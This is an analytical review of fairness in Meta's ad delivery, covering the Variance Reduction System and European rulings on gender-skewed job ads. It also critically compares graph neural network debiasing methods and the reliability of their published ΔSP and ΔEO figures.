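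Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022. It also decided to withdraw them for employment and credit ads, as Cormican (2022) told developers on its behalf in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*. Advertisers could no longer create such audiences in Meta's ad manager from August 25, and Meta paused the remaining ads that used them from October 12. In the notice, Meta calls the tool "an early way to address concerns" about fairness.

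For delivery, Meta had to build a new system, which it named the Variance Reduction System. While an ad is running, the system compares the people who see it with the people who were eligible to see it, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for different users to bring the two closer together. If $E_g$ is group $g$'s share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads its members normally see, and $D_g$ is its share of the times this ad was shown, then

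$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

If men make up 50 percent of an ad's eligible audience but the ad is shown to men 40 percent of the time, the variance is 10 percent. The Department of Justice's January 2023 *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* set targets for the end of that year of at most 10 percent variance by sex for 91.7 percent of housing ads, and by estimated race for 81.0 percent.

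This system could not have substituted for withdrawing the lookalike tool, because it compares the people who see an ad with the people eligible to see it. If 95 percent of the eligible audience were men, showing the ad to an audience that was 95 percent men would count as zero variance.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by running 36 pairs of ads and declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The system reduced the variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 race tests, and to below 5 percent in 15 of them. The variance by gender was mostly below 5 percent even without the system.

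Imana and colleagues could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were therefore bound to look fairly close to the target. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which suggests that the system works.

It also raised the cost of reaching a person by 12 percent on average, and each ad reached 9.8 percent fewer people for the same budget. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. The measure also counts how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

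Meta also uses the system for employment and credit ads, but voluntarily and without published targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, with three audiences. The ad went to Black users 43 to 44 percent of the time when it was declared as a housing ad, and 55 to 60 percent of the time when it was declared as an employment or credit ad. The latter range is not far below the 60 to 65 percent measured without the system. The test covered only one ad and few runs, but it gives little reason to assume that job ads get the same protection as housing ads.

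### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

European complaints about job ads have concerned how Facebook chooses who sees them. The campaign group Global Witness tested this in the United Kingdom by posting real job ads without targeting them by gender and letting Facebook decide who saw them. Men made up 96 percent of the people shown an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95 percent of those shown an ad for nursery nurses. The group found similar patterns in five other countries, including the Netherlands and France.

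On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the institute found that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

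This is weaker evidence about proxies than the audit, because the skew could come from gender itself, from proxies or from both. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* quotes the institute as stating that Meta acknowledged gender can be part of the algorithm. Meta declined to comment on the decision, which is not legally binding. It had said in 2023 that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but that restriction applies to how advertisers choose an audience, not to how Facebook delivers the ads.

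France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that Meta's system treats users differently by gender and that this is indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The authority also recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them, according to the fuller text of the story at LexisNexis. A Meta spokesperson said the company disagreed and was assessing its options.

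Those three months would have ended in early 2026, and there seems to be no public account of what Meta reported. US court oversight of the housing settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, and apparently no extension was announced. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* in October 2026, Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch women's rights group that brought the case with Global Witness, still cited the 2025 decision as confirmation of discrimination. She stressed that the test ads had used gender-neutral pictures and wording.

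## Methods that try to remove the leaked information

If leaked information about a protected trait causes the gap in predictions between groups, removing that information should close the gap. Methods that try to remove it therefore also test whether the leak is the cause, though the gap can also close for other reasons. For example, a bank's model that approves every client has no gap, and a model can learn to give two groups the same share of positive predictions while its internal representations still reveal each person's group.

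### A mask that the model learns

Wang and colleagues first masked features in the German credit data by hand, then built FairVGNN (2022), which learns during training which columns to mask. A generator keeps each column with a learned probability and draws random masks from these probabilities. A GNN turns the masked features into a representation of each client, which a classifier uses to predict the client's credit and a discriminator uses to try to predict the client's gender. Because the discriminator uses features after propagation, the generator can learn to mask a column that becomes a proxy for gender only after averaging across neighbors.

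The discriminator learns to guess correctly, and the generator learns to leave it undecided. Let $d_i$ be the discriminator's probability that client $i$ is a man, and let the mask $m$ have a 1 for each column kept and a 0 for each column hidden. The generator minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i-0.5)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert m-\mathbf{1}\rVert^2$$

The second term is a charge for every hidden column. Without it, hiding everything would be the easiest solution.

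The first term is closely related to $R$, the share of gender's variance that someone can recover from the features, which determined how much of a label gap reached the scores in the example of hobbies and computing. The best possible discriminator would output $g$, the true probability that a client with this representation is a man. The average of $g$ always equals the share of men, $p$, so

$$E\big[(g-0.5)^2\big] = R\,p(1-p) + (p-0.5)^2$$

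Only $R$ can change, and a perfectly trained generator would push it towards zero. But FairVGNN's discriminator is a single linear layer, so a more capable model might still recover gender when the discriminator cannot.

FairVGNN also limits the weight that the GNN can give to suspicious columns. If $k_j$ is the keep probability of column $j$, then every weight on that column must satisfy

$$|W_{ij}| \le \epsilon\,k_j$$

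With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a column that the generator always keeps can have a weight of up to 0.1, and one it keeps a fifth of the time can have a weight of up to 0.02.

On the German data, FairVGNN reduced a GCN's ΔSP from 35.2 to 1.7 points and its ΔEO from 25.2 to 0.9. Most of this reduction seems not to have depended on the masks. In a separate comparison, the full method had a ΔSP of 0.8, while a version with neither masks nor weight limits had a ΔSP of only 7.7, probably because the discriminator still influenced the GNN directly.

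The result was much weaker on the bail data, where race was the sensitive attribute. ΔSP fell from 7.4 to 6.5, not much more than the variation between runs, and ΔEO stayed at 5.0.

### Approving almost everyone

FairVGNN's accuracy on the German data was 70.2 percent, down from 73.4 for the plain GCN and almost exactly what approving every client would achieve. The published accuracy $a$ and F1 score show how close the model came to doing that, because together they give the share of all clients whom it correctly approved:

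$$TP = \frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

Since 70 percent of clients have good credit, the other shares follow by subtraction. The table shows these shares for several methods that Wang and colleagues ran on a GCN. NIFTY, by Agarwal and colleagues, who built the German network, trains a model to give similar representations before and after switching the sensitive attribute or slightly altering the data. EDITS, by Dong and colleagues, repairs features and edges before training. FairGNN is Dai and Wang's adversarial method.

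| German data, GCN | Accuracy | ΔSP | Clients approved (estimate) | Bad-credit clients approved (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 73.4% | 35.2 | 81% | 63% |
| EDITS | 71.6% | 4.1 | 84% | 71% |
| NIFTY | 69.9% | 5.7 | 92% | 86% |
| FairVGNN | 70.2% | 1.7 | 97% | 95% |
| FairGNN | 69.7% | 3.5 | 99% | 98% |

FairVGNN seems to have refused only about 3 percent of clients. With so few refusals, the gap between groups could hardly be large. Even a model that refused 3 percent at random would have an average ΔSP of only about 1.8 points in a test set of 250. The result is therefore weak evidence that the mask removed the right information.

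EDITS is more informative because it approved only slightly more clients than the plain GCN, yet its ΔSP fell to 4.1, about what chance alone would produce at that approval rate. The 35-point gap can therefore disappear without the model approving nearly everybody, which supports the view that information about recorded gender caused the gap. But gender was one of the columns, so the result does not separate the effect of the proxies from that of gender itself.

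Approving more people can make a model look more accurate when most of them do not default. In the Credit data, about 78 percent of card users did not default. FairVGNN raised a GCN's accuracy on these data from 73.7 to 78.0 percent and lowered ΔSP from 12.9 to 5.0, but by the same calculation, the share of defaulters whom the model wrongly approved rose from about 37 to 82 percent.

Neither ΔSP nor ΔEO measures false positives. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed *FairGSE*, a fairness-aware GNN meant to avoid high false positive rates, in response to the finding that fairness methods can raise them. The harm from false positives depends on the use. Showing an IT job advert to someone who works outside IT does little harm, but lending to someone who cannot repay may harm both the bank and the borrower.

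### An adversary that guesses the region

FairGNN, which Dai and Wang first posted in 2020, leaves the input features unchanged and tries to remove information about the protected trait from the model's internal representation. In the Pokec experiments, the protected trait was region, and FairGNN received it for only 200 users. A separate GCN learned from these users to predict the other users' regions. The main GCN then learned to predict each user's field of work, while an adversary learned to recover the known or estimated region from the main GCN's final representation. When the adversary succeeded, training adjusted the main GCN to make the region harder to recover.

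The full objective is

$$\min_{\text{classifier, estimator}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \ L_C + L_E + \alpha L_R - \beta L_A$$

where $L_C$, $L_E$ and $L_A$ are the errors of the classifier, the estimator and the adversary. The adversary tries to make $L_A$ small and the classifier tries to make it large. Because this kind of contest often fails to settle down, Dai and Wang added $L_R$, the absolute covariance between the predictions and the estimated region, which penalises regional differences directly.

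On Pokec-z, ΔSP fell from 9.9 to 0.9 points and ΔEO from 9.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, to 70.0 percent. Accuracy can fall this little when many users are close to the cut-off. Closing a 9-point gap means changing the predictions for about 4.5 percent of users in each region. If the model changes the most doubtful predictions, which were right perhaps 52 percent of the time, they become right 48 percent of the time, and overall accuracy drops by 0.04 × 4.5, or about 0.2 points. A less ordinary explanation is that region was nearly useless for predicting field of work.

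The experiment also doesn't show that removing leakage caused the whole drop. For the GCN, Dai and Wang gave the direct penalty $L_R$ a weight of 100 and the adversary a weight of 1. Removing either part left smaller gaps than a plain GCN had, but larger gaps than the full method had, so both contributed.

### Adding features from the other group

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *FairSIN* that masking features or deleting edges also discards information unrelated to the sensitive attribute. They propose neutralisation instead, which adds features typical of a person's neighbours from the other group.

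Suppose that the average value of a feature is $\mu_A$ in one region and $\mu_B$ in the other. If everyone's value is increased by $\delta$ times the average of the other region, the difference between the regions becomes

$$(\mu_A+\delta\mu_B)-(\mu_B+\delta\mu_A) = (1-\delta)(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

Setting $\delta = 0.5$ halves the difference between the regions, and setting $\delta = 1$ removes it. Values above 1 reverse the difference.

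Most Pokec users have nobody to borrow from, though. In Pokec-n, 46,134 of the 66,569 users have no friend in the other region. FairSIN therefore trains an MLP on the users who do have such friends, to predict the average features of those friends from the user's own features $x_i$. It then applies the MLP to everybody:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta\,\text{MLP}(x_i)$$

The full method repeats this at every layer and also uses an adversary. On Pokec-n, it reduced ΔSP from 3.8 to 0.6 and slightly increased accuracy. Yang and colleagues also tested the parts separately and reran the older methods:

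| Pokec-n, GCN | Accuracy | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 68.6% | 3.8 |
| FairGNN | 67.4% | 3.3 |
| FairVGNN | 66.1% | 1.7 |
| FairSIN with only the adversary | 68.4% | 2.5 |
| FairSIN with only neutralisation | 68.7% | 2.2 |
| FairSIN, complete | 69.3% | 0.6 |

FairVGNN lost 2.5 points of accuracy, which is consistent with masks discarding useful information. But neutralisation alone lowered ΔSP barely more than the adversary alone, and both results had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points across runs. Much of the complete method's advantage seems to come from combining the two. FairGNN had almost no effect here, although it had nearly eliminated a much larger gap in Dai and Wang's own tests.

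Yang and colleagues also say that the added features supply extra information, but this is true only in a limited sense. The MLP calculates them from features the model already has, so they can make existing information easier to use but cannot add anything new about the person.

According to the formula, the regional difference should return once $\delta$ exceeds 1, but on the Pokec networks fairness continued to improve up to $\delta = 10$. The MLP learns from the minority of users with friends in the other region, who may be unusual. If its estimates hardly differ between regions, a large $\delta$ mostly adds similar values for everyone that outweigh the original features, which would also explain why accuracy declined.

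### Keeping the sensitive part separate

FairSAD, introduced in *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024), tries to divide a model's representation into parts so that information about the sensitive attribute ends up in a part of its own. The model can then reduce the influence of that part without altering the rest. A generic objective of this kind, for a representation with a task part $t$ and a sensitive part $z$, is

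$$\min\ L_{\text{task}}(t) + \alpha\,L_{\text{sens}}(z) + \beta\,\text{dCor}(t,z)$$

The first term makes $t$ predict the label, the second makes $z$ predict the sensitive attribute, and the third penalises the distance correlation between the two parts.

*FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) tested FairSAD on the Credit data. Its ΔSP was 0.4, compared with 3.5 for APPNP, a standard GNN without debiasing. APPNP first processes each person's features with an MLP and then repeatedly averages the results over neighbours. FairSAD's accuracy was 78.1 percent and APPNP's was 80.9 percent. Since 78 percent of the card users did not default, FairSAD may have predicted that nearly everyone would not default, in which case the small ΔSP would be weak evidence of how well it separated the two parts.

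### Is the discarded information useful or only a proxy?

The case against removal is strongest for features such as the computer-building hobby in the earlier example, which was both a proxy for gender and relevant to the job. Masking it discards both kinds of information. On the other hand, some of the accuracy that a model loses may have come only from guessing gender, as it would with the irrelevant hobby. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases, but a comparison within each gender can. In this table, the AUC counts ties as half:

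| AUC of the hobby as a predictor of computing work | Irrelevant hobby | Relevant hobby |
|---|---|---|
| Among everyone | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Among men | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Among women | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Masking either hobby lowers the overall AUC to 0.50. Masking the irrelevant hobby doesn't make predictions worse within either gender, so that hobby was only a proxy for gender. Masking the relevant hobby makes the model worse at distinguishing among men and among women. The comparisons of FairVGNN, FairGNN and FairSIN report accuracy only for everyone together, so they don't show how much of each loss was the harmless kind that comes from removing a proxy.

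Neutralisation cannot avoid every loss either. Suppose that a model gives positive predictions to the same share $q$ of two groups, whose true shares are $r_0$ and $r_1$. It must be wrong about at least $|r_0-q|$ of the first group and $|r_1-q|$ of the second. If the smaller group makes up a share $w$ of the population, then

$$\text{error rate} \ge w \times \text{label gap}$$

The Twitter data have almost equal numbers of men and women and a label gap of 33.5 points. Any model with a ΔSP of zero would therefore misclassify at least 17 percent of these users, whether it removed information, neutralised it or separated it. Unless the label gap reflects discrimination, this is a real loss of accuracy caused by statistical parity, and a better debiasing method cannot eliminate it.

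### Equal averages at every step

A feature can also lose its group difference without losing its individual differences. Kariotakis and Konar built this into propagation itself. After each round of averaging over neighbours, their method, FairProp, shifts each person's representation by the difference between the overall average and the average of that person's group:

$$h_v \leftarrow h_v + \bar{h} - \bar{h}_{\text{group}(v)}$$

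If a value averages 0.6 in one region and 0.4 in another of the same size, the method subtracts 0.1 from the value for everyone in the first region and adds 0.1 for everyone in the second. The difference between two people in the same region stays the same. The method repeats this shift after every round, so it also removes any difference between the averages that the next round creates.

Kariotakis and Konar added this step to APPNP rather than a GCN:

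| | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | ΔSP, APPNP | ΔSP, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9% | 80.8% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism (bail data) | 67.1% | 66.8% | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | 67.7% | 67.3% | 6.6 | 0.2 |

Of the methods here, FairProp gives the clearest evidence about the cause. It changes only the difference between group averages in the representation, and most of the gap disappears while accuracy barely changes. The comparison is with the same model without the extra step, so other design differences can't explain the result. The Recidivism result needs some caution, however, because APPNP was a weak model there. Wang and colleagues found that a plain GCN was right 84.6 percent of the time on the same dataset.

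A gap of 3.5 points remained on Recidivism even though the averages were equal. As in the synthetic networks, one group's scores may vary more and so cross a cut-off far from the average more often, which gives the groups different shares of positive predictions. Kariotakis and Konar prove a bound on the gap in predicted probabilities that depends on both the distance between the averages and the spread within each group. They also offer an optional penalty on the spread.

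When a model predicts a number with a linear formula instead of choosing a category, equal averages are enough to remove the average gap completely. FairProp removed the gap on both Pokec networks with practically no loss, but on the German data it increased the average error from 0.404 to 0.481. Kariotakis and Konar acknowledge that exact equality can force a model to discard relevant information, and they propose a version that allows a small difference between the averages.

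### Filtering edges

If propagation strengthens proxies, weakening the responsible edges should also reduce the gap. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) introduced a method of this kind, SF-GNN. It flags an edge if the two people belong to the same group and either have a neighbour in common or include at least one well-connected person:

$$B_{ij} = H_{ij} \wedge (U_{ij} \vee T_{ij})$$

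$H$ stands for "same group", $U$ for "well connected" and $T$ for "common neighbour". During training, the model randomly drops some of the flagged edges and reduces the weight of the others. A second component penalises the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities.

The researchers tested the two components separately. Income, a new dataset, covers 14,821 people from US census data, with race as the sensitive attribute. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The NBA dataset covers 403 basketball players, and the task is to predict whose salary is above the median.

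| ΔSP | Plain GCN | SF-GNN | SF-GNN without the filter | SF-GNN without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 9.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| German | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Credit | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Income | 14.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| Pokec-n | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The complete method has a smaller gap than the plain GCN on all five datasets. The paper attributes the gains partly to targeted filtering, but on German, Credit and Income the gap was smaller without the filter. On Credit and Income, the penalty clearly accounted for most of the reduction. Because the penalty acts directly on the predictions, its success is weak evidence about where the gap came from. Filtering helped substantially only on NBA, where the test set has about 100 players.

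The filter may have done so little because its settings were mild. The strongest setting the researchers tried drops 30 percent of flagged edges and multiplies the weights of the rest by 0.7, so flagged edges keep 49 percent of their original weight on average. In Pokec-n, 95.7 percent of friendships are within one region. Even if the filter flagged all of these, they would still carry 91.6 percent of the total weight, and averaging over friends would still strengthen regional proxies. The experiment therefore shows that mild filtering changes little, but not that edges are unimportant.

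### Needing the attribute in order to remove it

Most of these methods require data on the protected trait whose influence they are meant to remove. FairVGNN needs it to train the discriminator, and FairSIN needs it to identify neighbours from the other group. SF-GNN uses it only during training, but FairProp also needs it when making predictions. Two people with identical features and neighbours would therefore receive different adjustments from FairProp if they belonged to different groups.

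Companies often don't know their users' protected traits. Dai and Wang cite a finding that only 14 percent of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public, and European data protection law restricts the processing of data on race, religion and political opinions. A company could estimate the missing trait, but only from the same hobbies, likes and friendships that leak it, and it would then be inferring something its users had chosen not to reveal.

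Dai and Wang prove that the estimates need not be accurate. Let $a$ be the share of users from the East among those whom the estimator places in the East, and $b$ their share among those whom it places in the West. If the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the model's predictions within each true region, then

$$\text{gap between estimated regions} = (a-b)\times\text{true gap}$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the visible gap is 60 percent of the true gap, so closing the visible gap also closes the true one. In tests on Pokec-z, using a considerably weaker estimator made the final model only slightly less fair.

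The condition about mistakes is less harmless than it sounds. Dai and Wang consider it generally true because the estimator and the classifier have no parameters in common. But both use the same profiles and friendships, so a user whose profile misleads one may well get an unusual prediction from the other. This invented example has 100 users in each region and an estimator that is right 80 percent of the time:

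| Users predicted to be in IT | Estimated East | Estimated West | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly from the East | 42 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 54 of 100 |
| Truly from the West | 8 of 20 | 38 of 80 | 46 of 100 |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The estimated regions have exactly the same rate, so a debiasing method would have nothing left to correct. The true gap is 8 points.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, warn that inaccurate estimates can make such methods useless or harmful. They tested Fairwos (2025), which generates substitute attributes when the real one is unavailable. On Pokec-z, it raised a GCN's ΔSP from 8.2 to 8.7 and its ΔEO from 6.5 to 8.5. With a GIN, ΔSP rose from 3.6 to 6.5, although the results varied a lot between runs.

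Grad2Fair itself neither uses nor estimates the sensitive attribute. It trains a first model and finds the people whom that model misclassifies. For each of them, it calculates how strongly the error would respond to small changes in the person's features, and rescales this sensitivity to a number $\tilde{k}_u$ between 0 and 1. A second model then trains on the same data with the weights

$$w_u = \begin{cases}1+\lambda\,\tilde{k}_u & \text{if the first model misclassified } u\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

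With $\lambda = 10$, the most sensitive of these mistakes counts eleven times as much as a correct prediction. The idea is that a biased model makes different kinds of mistakes for different groups, so correcting the most sensitive ones should mainly help the disadvantaged group. An optional earlier stage exaggerates the first model's bias to make these mistakes easier to find, by training the model on the people it is already most confident about.

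On Pokec-n, the method lowered a GCN's ΔSP from 2.8 to 0.9 and its accuracy from 68.6 to 67.2 percent. On Credit, ΔSP fell from 11.9 to 4.7, but with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across runs. The published accuracy and F1 for Credit imply that the share of defaulters wrongly predicted not to default rose from roughly 38 to 61 percent.

These results complicate the use of debiasing as evidence that leaked information causes the gap. Grad2Fair shrinks the gap without removing any features or edges or trying to hide the sensitive attribute. A gap of this kind may require leaked information, but how a model uses that information depends on which mistakes the training penalises most.

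The first model's mistakes also do not always reveal the groups. Zhu and colleagues found that the sensitivities of misclassified men and women hardly overlapped in the German data, but those of misclassified people from the two regions in Pokec-z overlapped completely, so the mistakes there contained little information about region. They added the stage that exaggerates bias for this reason, but it made results worse on some datasets, and the published figures for Credit and Pokec-n are for the method without it. Zhu and colleagues had to compare predictions between the actual groups to learn that the stage made the model less fair. A company without the sensitive attribute could not make this comparison, so it could not tell whether the method had narrowed or widened the gap between groups.

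## How large the gaps are and what their size depends on

Published values of ΔSP for a plain GCN range from zero to more than 80 points, but the largest values do not always mean the most unequal treatment. If the true labels differ widely between groups, an accurate model's predictions will too, while a model that gives everyone the same prediction has a ΔSP of zero. Researchers have also reported very different gaps for the same network.

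### Five datasets side by side

Qian and colleagues used the same procedure to train an MLP and a GCN on five datasets. Three of them, German, Credit and Bail, link people with similar records. Bail covers 18,876 defendants released between 1990 and 2009, and the sensitive attribute is race. The other two, Occupation and Sport, are networks of Twitter users. Sport links 3,508 American basketball and baseball players by who follows whom. The task is to predict a player's sport from five tweets, and the sensitive attribute is again race (black or white).

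| | Label gap | ΔSP, MLP | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, GCN with equal error rates (estimate) | ΔEO, MLP | ΔEO, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7.5 | 7.3 | 36.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 28.8 |
| Bail | 7.5 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit | 5.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Occupation | 33.5 | 21.4 | 25.2 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 16.0 |
| Sport | 85.5 | 30.4 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 9.0 | 3.5 |

The GCN's ΔSP is clearly larger than the label gap on German and Credit, about the same on Bail, and smaller on the two Twitter datasets. But prediction errors shrink ΔSP below the label gap even when error rates are equal in both groups. The fourth column therefore shows what ΔSP would be in that case, estimated from the GCN's accuracy and F1 score. The actual ΔSP is larger than this estimate on all five datasets, by about 34 points on German, 10 on Credit, 7 on Occupation, 4 on Sport and 2 on Bail.

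The Sport dataset has by far the largest ΔSP and the GCN's smallest ΔEO. Of the white players, 92 percent play baseball, compared with 7 percent of the black players. Someone who knew only a player's race could name the sport correctly 93 percent of the time. The MLP is right only 67 percent of the time, so five tweets reveal rather little about a player's sport. The GCN is right 95 percent of the time. Its ΔSP is nearly three times the MLP's, mainly because it is so much more accurate, but its ΔEO is smaller, which makes it the fairer model by that measure.

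The MLP's ΔSP on Bail makes it look fairer than it is. If its error rates were the same for both races, its ΔSP would be about 5 points, because the labels differ by 7.5 points between the races. Its ΔSP is only 0.8, so its error rates must differ by race in a way that offsets the difference in the labels. Its ΔEO is as large as the GCN's.

### Does the MLP really do better?

Qian and colleagues base their objection to networks built from similar records on a comparison of the MLP with the GCN. The MLP scores higher on seven of nine performance measures (accuracy, AUC and F1 on each of German, Bail and Credit). The GCN is ahead only on German, by 0.2 points of accuracy and 1.3 points of AUC. On Bail, the MLP's accuracy is 88.1 percent and the GCN's is 84.5 percent. The MLP also has the smaller ΔSP on all three datasets.

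For Credit, however, the MLP's average ΔSP of 2.26 over five runs appears to come almost entirely from one run. The standard deviation is 4.51, about twice the average. If the calculation divides by the number of runs, this is about the maximum for five numbers that cannot be negative, and the maximum occurs only when four of them are zero. The fifth run must then have had a ΔSP of about 11.3.

The accuracy figures fit this. The MLP's average of 76.91 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.94, is what four runs at 77.88 percent and one at 73.0 percent would give, and 77.88 percent of Credit users did not default. So the MLP almost certainly predicted "no default" for everyone in four runs. In the only run where it distinguished between users, its gap and accuracy were close to the GCN's 11.5 points and 73.6 percent. The Credit results therefore give no good reason to think that ignoring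 the edges makes predictions fairer.

The problem is milder on the German dataset. Judging by their accuracy and F1 scores, the MLP approved about 92 percent of clients and the GCN about 73 percent, which leaves the MLP less room for a gap.

Qian and colleagues extend their criticism to Pokec-z, Pokec-n and the NBA dataset, but their own results support it less well there. The edges in these datasets record real connections, and they help prediction. The GCN is more accurate than the MLP by 4.2, 2.7 and 4.7 points, respectively.

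### Reruns on Pokec and NBA

In the original study, using friendships raised ΔSP by about 6 points on each Pokec network. In the rerun by Qian and colleagues, ΔSP rose much less, from 2.8 to 4.8 on Pokec-z and from 6.6 to 7.8 on Pokec-n.

Other teams have trained plain GCNs on these networks. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on seven datasets and found larger gaps than the original study. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) used the smaller samples of Pokec users from Sasaki's 2025 benchmark.

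| ΔSP of a plain GCN | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Qian and colleagues | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2024 benchmark | 10.4 | 14.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | not used here | 3.8 |
| *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* | not used here | 1.6 |
| Sasaki, full networks | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Sasaki, smaller samples | 7.1 | 7.9 |
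| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, smaller samples | 2.3 | 9.7 |

The results for Pokec-n range from 1.6 to 14.7 points, so no single figure represents the gap on Pokec. A fairness method that reaches 3 points may have removed most of a gap or none of it, depending on the baseline. The teams used different sets of features, numbers of training labels and ways of choosing the final model. They may not even have predicted quite the same thing, since Sasaki's GCN was right about 90 percent of the time on the full networks, while the original was right 70 percent.

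Sasaki's counts also show the label gap between regions, which the original dataset statistics do not include. In both smaller samples, the label gap is about 3 points, while the GCN's ΔSP is more than twice that and its accuracy is below 70 percent. Most of the ΔSP in these samples must come from unequal error rates, as it seemed to in the original experiment. On the full Pokec-z network, where the model is far more accurate, the label gap is 6.6 points and ΔSP is 6.3, so the model mostly reproduces a difference in the labels.

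The NBA dataset is much smaller, with 403 American and overseas players linked by their relationships on Twitter. The original study reported a ΔSP of 7.9 for the GCN and 6.0 for the MLP, whereas Qian and colleagues reported 2.0 for the GCN and 4.0 for the MLP. The GCN had the larger ΔEO in both studies, by 11.7 points in the first and 2.5 in the second.

Bail is the reassuring exception. Qian and colleagues report a ΔSP of 7.4 for a GCN, Sasaki 8.3, and Zhu and colleagues 7.8 for a GIN, all close to the label gap of 7.5. The dataset is large, the two groups are almost equal in size, and most of these models predict quite well. (The much weaker APPNP model in the FairProp experiments had a gap of 18.4.)

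### Choosing the final model

A neural network changes with every pass through the training data, and someone has to decide which version to keep. Researchers usually decide by testing each version on a validation set, which is separate from both the training data and the final test data. Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY on the German data and applied three rules that earlier work had used:

| Which version to keep | Accuracy | ΔSP | ΔEO |
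|---|---|---|---|
| The fairest one above a minimum accuracy and AUC | 69.2% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| The one with the lowest validation error (loss) | 69.2% | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| The one with the highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 5.6 | 1.0 |

So a new fairness method could seem to cut the gap by two thirds when only the rule had changed. The original NIFTY paper used the second rule for NIFTY and the third for FairGNN, the competing method.

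The appendix to the audit has another comparison of the same rules for NIFTY on German, with ΔSP values of 1.7, 1.1 and 6.9. The second rule, which gave the largest gap in the first comparison, gives the smallest in this one. The choice of rule can therefore change the result a lot, but we can't tell from these figures which rule gives fairer models on German. Some of the differences are probably due to chance.

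Qian and colleagues propose using the same selection rule for all methods. Among versions whose validation accuracy, AUC and F1 are within 5 to 10 percent of the best values reached, they keep the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. This makes comparisons more even-handed, but it also selects for small gaps in the baselines, which may be one reason the Pokec gaps shrank.

It probably also explains the strange MLP results on Credit. Predicting "no default" for everyone gives an accuracy of 77.9 percent and an F1 score of 87.6, both high enough to pass. The AUC can also pass, since it does not depend on the cut-off. The gap is then exactly zero, so no other version can have a smaller one.

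Sasaki tested a related choice, the rule for stopping training, on nine datasets. The three rules aimed for the highest accuracy, the highest F1, or a mixture of both with small gaps. Sasaki then estimated how much of the variation in ΔSP came from this rule, from the fairness method and from the type of GNN:

| Share of the variation in ΔSP | Fairness method | Type of GNN | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
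| Networks built from similar records | 55% | 7% | 38% |
| Social networks (Pokec) | 84% | 1% | 15% |
| Knowledge graphs | 49% | 4% | 47% |

On the networks built from knowledge graphs (databases of facts, such as Wikidata), the stopping rule mattered about as much as the fairness method, although papers on fairness methods usually discuss it far less.

### How much can be chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same population would give a slightly different ΔSP. If a model gives a positive prediction to a share $p$ of people, and the test set has $n_0$ people from one group and $n_1$ from the other, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about

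$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)}$$

For a German test set of 172 men and 78 women, with three quarters of clients approved, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is 0.433 × 0.137, or about 6 points. Most of this error comes from the small number of women. With 10,000 men and the same 78 women, it would still be almost 5 points.

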